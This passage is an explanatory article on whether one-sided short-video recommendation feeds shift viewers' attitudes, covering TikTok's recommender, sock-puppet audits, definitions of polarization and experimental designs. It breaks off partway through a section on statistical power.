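# How One-Sided Short-Video Feeds Shift Viewers' Attitudes: Mechanisms, Experiments and Evidence

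## What is a one-sided feed, and what counts as a shift in attitude?

Short-video apps such as TikTok and Kuaishou show each user a feed, a continuous stream of clips selected by software. A feed is one-sided about a subject when all or nearly all of its videos on that subject take the same side, such as when every clip about a president praises him or every clip about a trade deal attacks it. In recent years, computer scientists and political scientists have run experiments to find out whether such feeds change what viewers think, by how much and for how long. Researchers do not always use terms the same way, and "polarization" in particular refers to several different outcomes.

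### How the feed picks the next clip

When someone opens a short-video app, a clip starts to play automatically, and they watch it or swipe to the next. A recommendation system, or recommender, determines which videos to send, as *Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* (2025) describes. This software usually chooses and orders the items in a user's feed by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will watch, like, share or comment.

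TikTok has published an outline of the recommender behind its main feed, For You. The recommender retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. For each video, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, share it, finish it, skip it or watch it for a certain time. It combines these estimates into one score and ranks the videos by score. It then replaces some of the top videos if they are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. Other rules exclude some videos, such as those from account holders under 16. The estimates are based partly on the user's own history and partly on other people's. If two users have engaged with the same two videos, a third video that one of them engaged with becomes more likely to be recommended to the other.

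The company gives only a rough idea of how much each signal counts. According to TikTok (2023), watching a longer video from beginning to end is a strong sign of interest, while living in the same country as the creator is a weak one. Watch time matters so much because the videos play automatically, so viewers don't show interest by clicking on a title as they would on other sites. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) describes watch time as a key indicator in place of the click.

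Watch time is a noisy indicator of interest because it depends on the length of the clip, and some of it accumulates before viewers realize they are not interested. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) also cites work in which direct survey questions revealed interest that watch time, likes and shares had missed. Nor can engagement data replace a measure of opinion, since one viewer may watch an attack on a politician to the end in full agreement and another in fury, and both produce the same watch time.

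Still, watching and skipping steer the feed quickly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok's mobile app with sock-puppet accounts, automated accounts that imitate users. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the corresponding shares were 44.5% and 1.5%. In a separate test of accounts with a history of cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if they kept watching it, 16% if they began to skip it, and 4.75% if they marked each cooking video "Not Interested".

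But a feed that narrows to one topic, such as cooking, isn't necessarily one-sided. A feed could fill up with videos about a politician and still contain as much praise as criticism. Researchers can audit the platforms to check whether real recommenders also sort by viewpoint.

### One-sided feeds, filter bubbles and rabbit holes

A feed is one-sided about particular subjects, not as a whole. In the week-long experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Opinion Polarization on Short Video Consumption* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024), for instance, a participant could get only favorable videos about Isaac Newton and only unfavorable ones about Christopher Columbus, among many clips about neither.

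Two better-known terms, "filter bubble" and "rabbit hole", describe narrower kinds of one-sided feed. In a filter bubble, the recommender mostly repeats the viewpoint that the user has already watched. In a rabbit hole, the recommendations stay on the user's side but become more extreme as the user keeps watching. For example, if someone watches a clip in favor of stricter gun laws, most of the next ten clips in a filter bubble would also favor stricter laws, while those in a rabbit hole might start with background checks and end with the confiscation of all firearms. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction and test the two separately in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

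A one-sided feed can also run against what the viewer has watched or believes, because an experimenter has assigned it, because the platform favors one side, or because nearly everyone posting about the subject that week is angry about it. Experiments with such feeds can test whether viewers change their minds, whereas a filter bubble mostly reinforces a leaning they already have. Many feeds that researchers call slanted are only partly one-sided. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, the slanted recommender offered three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the opposite side.

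TikTok acknowledges the risk of "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos" and says that it mixes in other material. It also says the feed generally does not play two videos in a row with the same sound or by the same creator. A feed could follow that rule and still show ten hostile clips about one politician in a row, if each had a different creator and soundtrack.

### One viewer's shift and a population's polarization

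The simplest outcome to measure is a sentiment judgment, a viewer's overall rating of a subject from bad to good. Du and colleagues asked participants to rate their overall impression of each figure from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). An attitude shift is a change in a person's evaluation that watching the videos causes. Ratings can also change because people see the news, talk to friends or answer a little differently the second time, so a before-and-after difference counts as a shift only if some comparison rules out those other causes.

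*Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarization as a property of group relations, so a change in a single viewer's attitude does not count as polarization under that definition.

A small invented example shows how two groups' average ratings can move apart without anyone giving an extreme rating. Twenty people rate a historical figure on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They are split into two groups of ten, and in each group five people answer 3 and five answer 4, so both groups average 3.5. One group then sees only positive videos about the figure, and two of its members move from 3 to 4. The other sees only negative videos, and four of its members move from 4 to 3. The averages are now 3.7 and 3.1, although every rating before and after the videos was a 3 or a 4.

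| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two group averages | 0 | 0.6 |
| Distance between the highest and lowest rating | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of all twenty ratings | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Average distance from the neutral rating of 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The groups have moved apart, yet the twenty people as a whole are closer to neutral, and their standard deviation (how far individual ratings typically lie from the average) is very slightly smaller than before. These numbers are plausible. In the study by Du and colleagues, the average rose from 3.543 to 3.714 after positive videos and fell from 3.533 to 3.148 after negative ones, so the larger shift moved the average closer to the middle of the scale.

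Whether the twenty people polarized depends on the definition. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word, including the distance between the two most extreme opinions, the dispersion of all opinions, and "group divergence", which they measure as the distance between group averages. They argue that for any two of the nine, one can construct a case in which polarization increases in one sense and stays the same or falls in the other, and the table is such a case. They also point out that the word can refer to a state (the public is polarized) or a process (it is polarizing), and a population can be polarizing while still far from polarized.

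In real populations too, how widely opinions are scattered is a very poor guide to whether people have split into two camps. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compares the spread of political positions within countries with their bimodality, the degree to which people cluster in two camps. Across 131 countries, the rank correlation between the two was -0.15.

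Polarization of opinion on a single subject is called issue polarization, a term with two common uses. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) applies it to divergence in people's opinions on specific policy matters. Liu and colleagues apply it to individuals whose opinions on an issue shift towards the relative extremes. The example shows issue polarization in the first sense, at least between the groups, but little if any in the second, since most of those who changed their rating became more neutral.

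Polarization also depends on who gets which feed. If all twenty people had received the positive videos, ratings would have risen and no gap would have opened, however strong the effect. If the positive videos had gone to those who already answered 4 and the negative ones to those who answered 3, people just as easily swayed would have produced some 5s and some 2s, and the population would have polarized by every measure in the table. Experiments usually assign feeds at random, while a real platform's recommender selects them based largely on what each person has watched before. An experiment can therefore show that one-sided videos shift judgments without showing how much they would polarize the public.

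Affective polarization concerns feelings about people and not opinions about issues. It combines warmth towards one's own political side with dislike of the other. Most scholars treat it as the distance between the two, according to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), although some look at dislike of the other side alone. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, writes the distance as a formula:

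affective polarization = (1/N) × Σ (average warmth towards own group − average warmth towards other group)

The sum runs over all N people. Someone who rates their own party 80 out of 100 and the opposing party 30 contributes 50. If the second rating drops to 20, the contribution rises to 60, even if that person's views on taxes, guns and other issues haven't changed. Conversely, a week of hostile videos about Thomas Edison may lower a viewer's opinion of him without affecting how that viewer feels about a political party.

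The phrase "opinion polarization" has more than one meaning in this research. Du and colleagues define it as a widening divergence in people's stances, in which moderate opinions give way to more extreme ones. In their experiment, however, participants undergo "exposure" to opinion polarization, which there means the positive or negative slant of the videos. Their conclusion that opinion polarization significantly affected users' sentiments therefore means that one-sided feeds moved ratings of the figures, not that participants split into camps. In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, opinion polarization is the absolute difference between the average opinions of two groups, which would be 0.6 in the example above. The two results are therefore not evidence about the same thing.

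### Points, shares of the range and standard deviations

Studies report the size of a shift in three main units. The most direct is the scale point. In the example, the negative group fell by 0.4 points. Scale points are easy to picture but hard to compare across questionnaires, since 0.4 points is a noticeable change on a scale from 1 to 5 but a very small one on a scale from 0 to 100.

Expressing the shift as a share of the scale's range removes that difficulty. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* gives the conversion for a single score:

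share of range = (observed score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so the fall of 0.4 points is 10% of the range and would correspond to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A change twice as large on the original scale is still twice as large after the conversion.

Liu and colleagues report policy attitudes on an index from 0 to 1. They explain that in their gun-control study, a change of 0.04 on the index is equivalent to 16% of respondents moving up one level on each of its five-point questions. One level is a quarter of the range, and 16% of a quarter is 0.04. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same change would be 0.16 points. This average doesn't show how individuals moved, because it could also come from half as many people each moving two levels, or from many people moving up while somewhat fewer moved down.

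The remaining unit is the standard deviation. Researchers divide the difference between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much individual scores vary within the groups being compared. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a shift of 0.4 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If people largely agree to begin with and the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, the same shift is 0.8 standard deviations. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, an antidepressant study that involved the same choice of units, warns that standardized effects are sensitive to such features of the sample and to the questionnaire's reliability. Standardized effects also don't show where on the scale people moved, such as from "poor" to "neutral" or from "good" to "excellent". To convert a standardized effect back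 into scale points, a reader needs the standard deviation used to calculate it.

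## Do real short-video platforms serve one-sided feeds?

Two audits published in 2026 found that TikTok gives accounts trained on partisan videos a feed that leans the same way, although some videos from the other side still appear. But trained accounts soon received almost no videos about vaccines or climate change. Research on other platforms has mostly measured topics, not viewpoints.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

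Platforms do not publish their ranking data, so researchers study the feeds with sock-puppet accounts. In a training phase, each account watches videos the researchers chose. It then scrolls through its feed while software logs every recommendation. The researchers label the logged videos, often with language models checked against human raters, and compare accounts that differ only in their training.

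*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind and covered the presidential campaign. The researchers created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. The Democratic and Republican accounts first trained by watching up to 400 videos from channels on their assigned side, for a minute each. After a day's pause, they scrolled through the For You feed for six days, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the training and served as a neutral baseline.

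Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to be included in the analysis, and these produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models used the transcripts to classify whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked, with labels decided by vote. Only 23% of the distinct videos had an English transcript, so the analysis leaves out most of what the accounts were shown, including any message conveyed only through images.

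### Partisan skew on TikTok

Both groups of trained accounts received feeds that leaned towards their own side, and the lean grew as the election approached. It was stronger for Republican accounts, which received about 11.5% more videos that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

Democratic accounts saw more opposing videos than Republican accounts mostly because they saw more attacks on their own party (14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts). Both groups rarely saw praise of the other party (2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones).

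Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether Republican-aligned videos were simply more popular. The gap in likes, comments, shares and other public measures would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew, but the researchers could not see private measures such as watch time. Eight of the twelve Democratic training channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may therefore have matched the two groups with different audiences for reasons other than party.

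Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, came closer to measuring how one-sided a single account's feed becomes. They assigned eight accounts to each topic, four on each side. They trained each account by having it watch in full, like and bookmark 25 videos from its side. For the next 15 days, the account scrolled for about an hour a day and did the same with any recommended video that took its side or was about cooking.

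| Topic of training | Videos on that topic in 15 days, all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon made up 60 to 80% of the feed for accounts trained on them. Most took the side the account had watched, with only occasional videos from the other side, and the balance did not shift over time. This fits the description of a filter bubble. The team did not rate how extreme the videos were, so it is unclear whether the accounts also entered a rabbit hole.

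For the other three topics, cooking videos took over the feeds. They also displaced political videos when Pecher and colleagues trained accounts on both topics from the start. A person with several interests may therefore see far fewer political videos than these single-interest accounts did.

Results also depend on how the accounts are trained. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan election videos did not receive meaningfully personalized political recommendations. The accounts in the 2024 election audit also only watched, but they watched hundreds of videos from a few channels. Likes and bookmarks are stronger signals, so feeds trained with them may be more one-sided than those of people who only watch.

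The direction of the skew can also change. In 2024 it favored Republicans. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides of US politics. On a scale from -1 (all videos against right-wing politics) to 1 (all in favor), their feeds started at about -0.7 and ended at about -0.8. Both times the skew was against the party that held the presidency. One possible explanation is that people post and share more attacks on whoever is in power, but neither study tested this.

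For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026. Accounts critical of Trump earned more likes, shares and saves per view than accounts that supported him. The study found no detectable difference between the two sides in reach, measured as views relative to followers, but it could rule out only fairly large differences.

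The same data show how easily an audit can produce a false skew. When Ibrahim and Girmay treated every hourly reading as an independent observation, the reach gap on Israel and Palestine had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but it vanished when they compared accounts instead. They then assigned the political labels at random, so that no real effect could exist, and the hourly analysis still produced a significant gap 95% of the time.

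But equal reach doesn't rule out one-sided feeds. If a thousand people see only praise of a president and another thousand see only attacks, both kinds of video reach the same number of viewers.

### Why YouTube Shorts looked different

Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) found in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* that recommendations on YouTube's short-video feed moved away from politics. They started from 2,124 videos about the South China Sea dispute and 281 about Taiwan's 2024 election, opened each one in a fresh browser, and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations. Relevance to the original topic fell almost to zero by the first recommendation. Entertainment dominated from then on, and the tone became more joyful. Watching each video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute made little difference to the drop in relevance.

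These results don't show whether YouTube is less likely than TikTok to create one-sided feeds. The YouTube browsers had no login, cookies or history, so YouTube could base its recommendations only on one video and the current session. TikTok's trained accounts had histories of dozens or hundreds of videos, and its untrained accounts received much less politics than the trained ones. The results suggest that a political feed mostly comes from personalization. People who stop for partisan videos may get many more of them, while those who don't may see little politics of any kind. To compare the recommenders, an audit would have to train accounts on both platforms in the same way.

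### Narrowing on Chinese platforms

Simple bots that watch or skip by fixed rules behave more consistently than people do. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two software agents, each on the recorded browsing of a real user. The agents processed the images and sound of each video and predicted how long their user would watch. They browsed from new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 interactions, the number of different categories in a window of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

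The team also tested how readily a feed changes when its user does. Each agent browsed normally for 400 steps on Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. It then reversed its habits for another 400, lingering on what it would have skipped and skipping what it would have watched. The "bubble escape potential" compares the mix of categories in the two phases:

escape potential = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

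P and P′ are the shares of each category before and after the reversal, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A score of 0 means the mix stayed the same, and 1 means the two phases shared no categories.

| Platform | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

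Bilibili's feed changed most for both agents, and Douyin's barely changed for the second, but two agents are too few to rank the platforms reliably. Zhao and colleagues also had no matching account that kept its old habits, so ordinary turnover in the feed may explain part of each score. Categories such as comedy and music also don't show which viewpoints the videos express.

### Partisan skew and a verdict on one subject

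Even audits that measure viewpoint rarely measure it for one person or policy. In the 2024 election audit, a video that praised a Republican senator and one that attacked Kamala Harris both counted as Republican-aligned. A mostly Republican-aligned feed might therefore include an attack on Harris in every video or hardly mention her. To find a one-sided feed in the strict sense, researchers would have to count the favorable and unfavorable videos about each subject in each account's feed.

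The flat-earth accounts come closest to having one-sided feeds, because flat-earth videos concern a single claim. Pecher and colleagues trained these accounts on believers' videos. When flat-earth videos then appeared in the feeds, most were by believers, but after five days cooking videos dominated them.

Bots also have no attitudes, so an audit measures only exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in videos favorable to their own party. But respondents were reporting what they remembered seeing, and the sample was not representative. The survey also did not test whether the videos had changed their opinions, which requires trials with human viewers.

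### How viewing feeds back into the feed

A recommender learns from how viewers respond to the videos it picks, so a feedback loop can reinforce an interest that began with a few clips. In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced its "rabbit hole effect", meaning the repetition of similar videos. TikTok disputes the findings, which concern mental health and body image, not political opinion.

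A randomized experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers a rare view of the loop in real users' feeds. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyzed a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

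score = f(user, video, context) + b

The function f is the usual personalized score and b is a fixed bonus. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in the user's feed, so nobody received more than one promoted clip. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of those assigned to the promotion received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the promotion group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These are intent-to-treat effects, which average over everyone assigned to the promotion, including the majority who never received a reminder. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference was no longer detectable.

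The mix of videos changed as well, and much of the change outlasted the promotion:

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | -1.14% | -0.94% |
| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | -1.83% | -1.29% |

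These changes are small. Games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the feed, or less than one extra clip a day for a user who receives 400.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related material. In their account, it rarely offered these users such videos, so it collected little evidence that they would watch them. The promotion produced that evidence, and later recommendations reflected it. Consistent with this, the categories that gained the most were those popular with the same viewers as celebrity entertainment. But Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender's internal updates, and they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people keener on the app. The implied effect on users who saw a reminder because of the promotion is a 93% rise in late-night use, which is large for a single clip that usually lasted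 under thirty seconds.

The experiment suggests that a brief change in what people see can affect their feeds for weeks, though it concerned topics rather than viewpoints. If the same happens with videos for or against a politician, the feed could keep renewing an attitude shift that would otherwise fade.

### Can users correct their feeds?

TikTok users can reduce how often a topic appears in their feeds, but the most effective tool, the "Not Interested" button, is hard to find. It sits in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video. In one test by Kaplan and colleagues, it reduced cooking videos much more than skipping did. Across 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked clearly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

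The correction did not always last. After 200 videos of signaling disinterest, some accounts began to watch the topic again while matched accounts kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the first kind of account then received significantly more videos on the topic:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
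| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A feed can be expected to show somewhat more videos on a topic when a viewer returns to it, since watching is a sign of interest. But someone who is trying to avoid betting videos and gives in and watches them for an evening may find the feed full of them again.

These tests did not include politics, so it is unclear whether marking hostile clips about a politician as "Not Interested" would bring more favorable clips or just fewer clips about that politician. Watching both sides may not balance the feed either, since the four accounts that did so in January 2026 still received mostly videos from one side.

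## How can an experiment isolate the effect of the feed?

Surveys of real users can't show whether a feed changes opinions, because people choose videos they already agree with and the recommender bases later videos on those choices. Someone who dislikes a politician may watch hostile clips to the end, receive more of them and go on disliking the politician. The feed and the opinion would match even if the clips had no effect.

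Experiments break this circle by randomizing part of the feed. If a coin toss determines who gets the hostile clips, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later gap in their opinions that is too large to be chance must come from the difference in their feeds. Experiments randomize different parts of the feed, and those with more control are usually less realistic.

### Six designs

In a **forced-exposure** design, participants must watch the videos that researchers assign. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a TikTok clone and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. A fifth of them could not skip any videos. Their feeds contained clips by pro-China influencers, clips from Chinese state media, or placebo videos unrelated to China or politics. Because no one in this design can skip, the difference between groups measures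 the average effect of watching the clips.

Many people who are made to watch a video in an experiment would have swiped away on a real app, and they may react differently from the people who stay. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN most persuaded the people least likely to choose to watch it. In such cases, forced exposure overstates the effect on the real audience.

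**Free choice within an assigned feed.** The other four fifths of the participants could skip any clip. Their feeds mixed the China clips with entertainment or, in the placebo group, contained no China clips. Being able to skip made the amount they watched more realistic, but unlike a real feed, theirs didn't adapt to their choices.

Noy and Rao (2026) registered a related trial, *Social Media Viewership Experiment*, in September 2026, in which 500 people would each scroll through TikTok videos for 20 minutes. The researchers planned to randomly set the share of political videos at 0, 10, 20 or 30%, and to do the same separately for lifestyle videos. Comparing several shares lets researchers check whether a response levels off or keeps growing as the share rises. Noy and Rao planned to measure engagement with each video, not attitudes, and their design varies the amount of political content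 but not its slant. Researchers could test one-sided feeds by randomizing the share of favorable clips about a subject in the same way. The registration lists September 22 as the end date, but Noy and Rao had published no results by early December.

**Altered recommendations.** Liu and colleagues had participants use an imitation of YouTube and pick each new video from four recommendations. They compared a slanted recommender, which offered three videos from the side just watched and one from the other, with a balanced one that offered two from each. This design comes closest to testing the recommender itself, because viewers' choices affect what they see next.

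The difference in what people actually watch can be much smaller than "three to one" suggests. If viewers choose at random, the first video they choose has a 75% chance of matching the side of the opening video. That chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the next three choices, because anyone who picks an opposing video gets three more from that side. The average over four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender. The experiment tests this difference of about 12 percentage points, plus whatever viewers' own preferences add.

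**Encouragement.** Researchers can also leave people in their own apps and encourage them, sometimes with payment, to follow certain accounts. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. They encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Because a recommendation is easy to ignore, they also randomized the incentive. Some people got only the recommendation, some could earn $1 for each confirmed follow, and some could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos.

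This design covers months of viewing, alongside everything else in people's feeds. But the incentives can change more than the accounts people follow. Those who took the quizzes spent about 10% more time on social media overall. Paid followers may also respond less than ordinary ones. Chmel and colleagues expect people to feel closer to creators they found themselves, so the study's estimates may be a lower bound.

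**Re-ranking.** A browser extension can reorder a person's feed in real time without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day trial with 1,256 people on X, in which a language model identified hostile political posts and an extension moved them up or down the feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such trials, notes that an extension can also edit a post's metrics or insert short surveys.

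The method is harder to use for short videos because people mostly watch them on phones. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used a Chrome extension to hide a small random share of the videos in people's own feeds on TikTok's website. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed tool on the desktop version of YouTube Shorts and describes moving to mobile as an open challenge.

One way to isolate the effect of the feed is to switch personalization off. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a two-week experiment of this kind with 612 people in the EU. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, registered a four-week trial with three groups of 250. One group logs out of Douyin so that personalization stops, one gives up the app, and one uses it as usual. The outcomes include issue polarization.

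These trials use the real app and measure the effect of personalization as a whole, not the effect of one-sidedness alone. A feed without personalization may contain less politics or lean the same way for everyone. People may also use the app less, as the 88 TikTok users in *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) did, and any change in their opinions could come from spending less time on it.

Platforms can run much larger trials than outside researchers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure engagement. A platform could also survey the people in a control group like this about their opinions.

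Trials that assign feeds to individual viewers miss any effect on creators. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that creators learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. The control group would be exposed to that change too, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

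### Opposite, balanced and placebo feeds

The measured effect of a feed depends on what the comparison group watched. In the earlier invented example, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 3.7 in the group that saw positive videos and fell to 3.1 in the group that saw negative ones. Suppose a third group watches only cooking videos and stays at 3.5, while a fourth watches equal amounts of praise and criticism and ends at 3.3 because the criticism makes a stronger impression.

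| Compared with | Effect of positive feed | Effect of negative feed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite feed | +0.6 | -0.6 |
| Placebo feed (cooking) | +0.2 | -0.4 |
| Balanced feed | +0.4 | -0.2 |

Comparing viewers of opposite feeds usually produces the largest gap in attitudes, so this design needs the fewest participants. Du and colleagues used it in their week-long experiment. But the gap alone doesn't show how much each feed contributed. Comparing each group's attitudes before and after the videos helps, provided that nothing else changed opinions in the meantime.

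Researchers can compare a one-sided feed with a placebo feed to measure the whole effect of watching one-sided videos on a subject, including the effect of hearing about it at all. If they use a balanced feed for comparison instead, the subject stays constant and they can isolate the effect of the slant. This second comparison is the relevant one for a platform considering whether to mix in opposing views.

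Some trials need more than one comparison group. Chmel and colleagues gave one group nothing and encouraged a second to follow non-political creators. The second group helps separate the effect of political videos from the effect of spending more time on social media. A third group got similar political messages by email and text, which helps separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the content.

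### The effect of assignment and the effect per minute

When participants can skip videos, researchers must decide whose opinions to compare. An intent-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned group, including people who skipped every relevant video. It estimates what would happen if a platform put those videos in people's feeds. A small effect could mean that the videos don't persuade, or that few people watch them.

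Suppose researchers mix clips hostile to a politician into the feeds of 1,000 people and show another 1,000 only entertainment. Half of each group are critics of the politician and half are supporters. Suppose also that each minute of hostile clips lowers a viewer's rating of the politician by 0.08 points. Comparing heavy watchers with light ones, instead of comparing the two groups, would bring back the original problem.

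| | Critics | Supporters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating after entertainment only | 2.80 | 3.80 | 3.30 |
| Minutes of hostile clips watched, if assigned | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average rating after the mixed feed | 2.60 | 3.76 | 3.18 |

Within the mixed-feed group, critics watched two minutes more than supporters and rated the politician 1.16 points lower. The apparent effect of 0.58 points per minute is more than seven times the true effect because critics already disliked the politician.

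The random assignment offers a way around this. It affects how much people watch but has nothing to do with what they thought beforehand, so researchers can use it as what statisticians call an instrument:

effect per minute = intent-to-treat effect / difference in average minutes watched

The intent-to-treat effect is 3.18 − 3.30 = −0.12 points, and the difference in viewing is 1.5 minutes. Dividing the effect by the difference in viewing gives −0.08 points per minute, the correct answer. Incerti and colleagues used a form of this approach called two-stage least squares, which also adjusts for characteristics such as age and education.

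If some people are more easily swayed than others, the result is an average that gives more weight to people who watch more. In the example, a critic would count five times as much as a supporter. The method also assumes that assignment affects opinions only through the minutes watched. If supporters swipe away after two seconds but are annoyed that the clip appeared, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of their annoyance to viewing time. An effect measured over a few minutes also does not show what ten hours of viewing would do.

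### Guessing the purpose, dropping out and answering twice

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Comparing opposite feeds doesn't cancel this out, because people who try to please will rate a figure higher after praise and lower after criticism, which widens the gap. Du and colleagues tried to hide the purpose of their study by adding videos and questions on unrelated subjects. These distractors made up 20 of the 30 videos each day and half of the 40 questionnaire items, including one about Jackie Chan's acting.

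The distractor questions also served as a check. The week's videos did not cover those subjects, so a change in their ratings would have suggested that participants were simply using the scale differently the second time.

Research ethics limit how much researchers can hide from participants. Incerti and colleagues, for example, told participants in advance that they might see content from the Chinese government. Researchers can also record actions that take more effort than ticking a box on a survey. Incerti's team tracked whether people clicked through to a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings, and Chmel and colleagues measured donations to liberal and conservative causes.

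Attrition, the loss of participants before the final survey, can make a feed appear to change attitudes when it hasn't. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 who rate a politician 4 and 50 who rate him 3. One group gets hostile videos, and 20 of those who gave a 4 quit in irritation. The average among the remaining 80 is 3.375 instead of 3.5, although nobody changed their mind.

Researchers can calculate trimming bounds to see how much such losses could matter. They remove 20 people from the complete group as well, first those with the highest ratings and then, in a separate calculation, those with the lowest. The complete group's average is 3.375 without the highest raters and 3.625 without the lowest, so the estimated effect lies between 0 and −0.25. Incerti and colleagues planned to use such bounds or reweight the data if dropout rates differed significantly between groups.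 They also screened out inattentive people before showing the videos, so that the feed could not influence who failed the check.

Many studies ask viewers the same questions before and after the videos. This makes the estimates more precise, because attitudes vary far more between people than they do within one person over a week. But the first survey can reveal the study's purpose, and people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. In their three filter-bubble studies, Liu and colleagues left about a week between the first survey and the videos.

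Measuring the same people more than once does not replace a comparison group. In *For you vs. for everyone*, all participants had a normal week followed by a less personalized one, so any other difference between the weeks could also have affected the results. *Counting How the Seconds Count* avoided this problem by randomizing the order of its two sessions.

A study that measures many outcomes can also find effects by chance. If 20 independent outcomes have no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Researchers therefore correct for the number of tests, and many preregister their studies by filing their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting the data. They can still revise the plan openly. After a pilot with 500 people, Incerti and colleagues added the per-minute analysis, moved more of the sample to the free-choice feeds, and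 filed the new plan before running the full study.

### How many participants does a trial need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance level of 5%. For two groups of equal size, the required number is:

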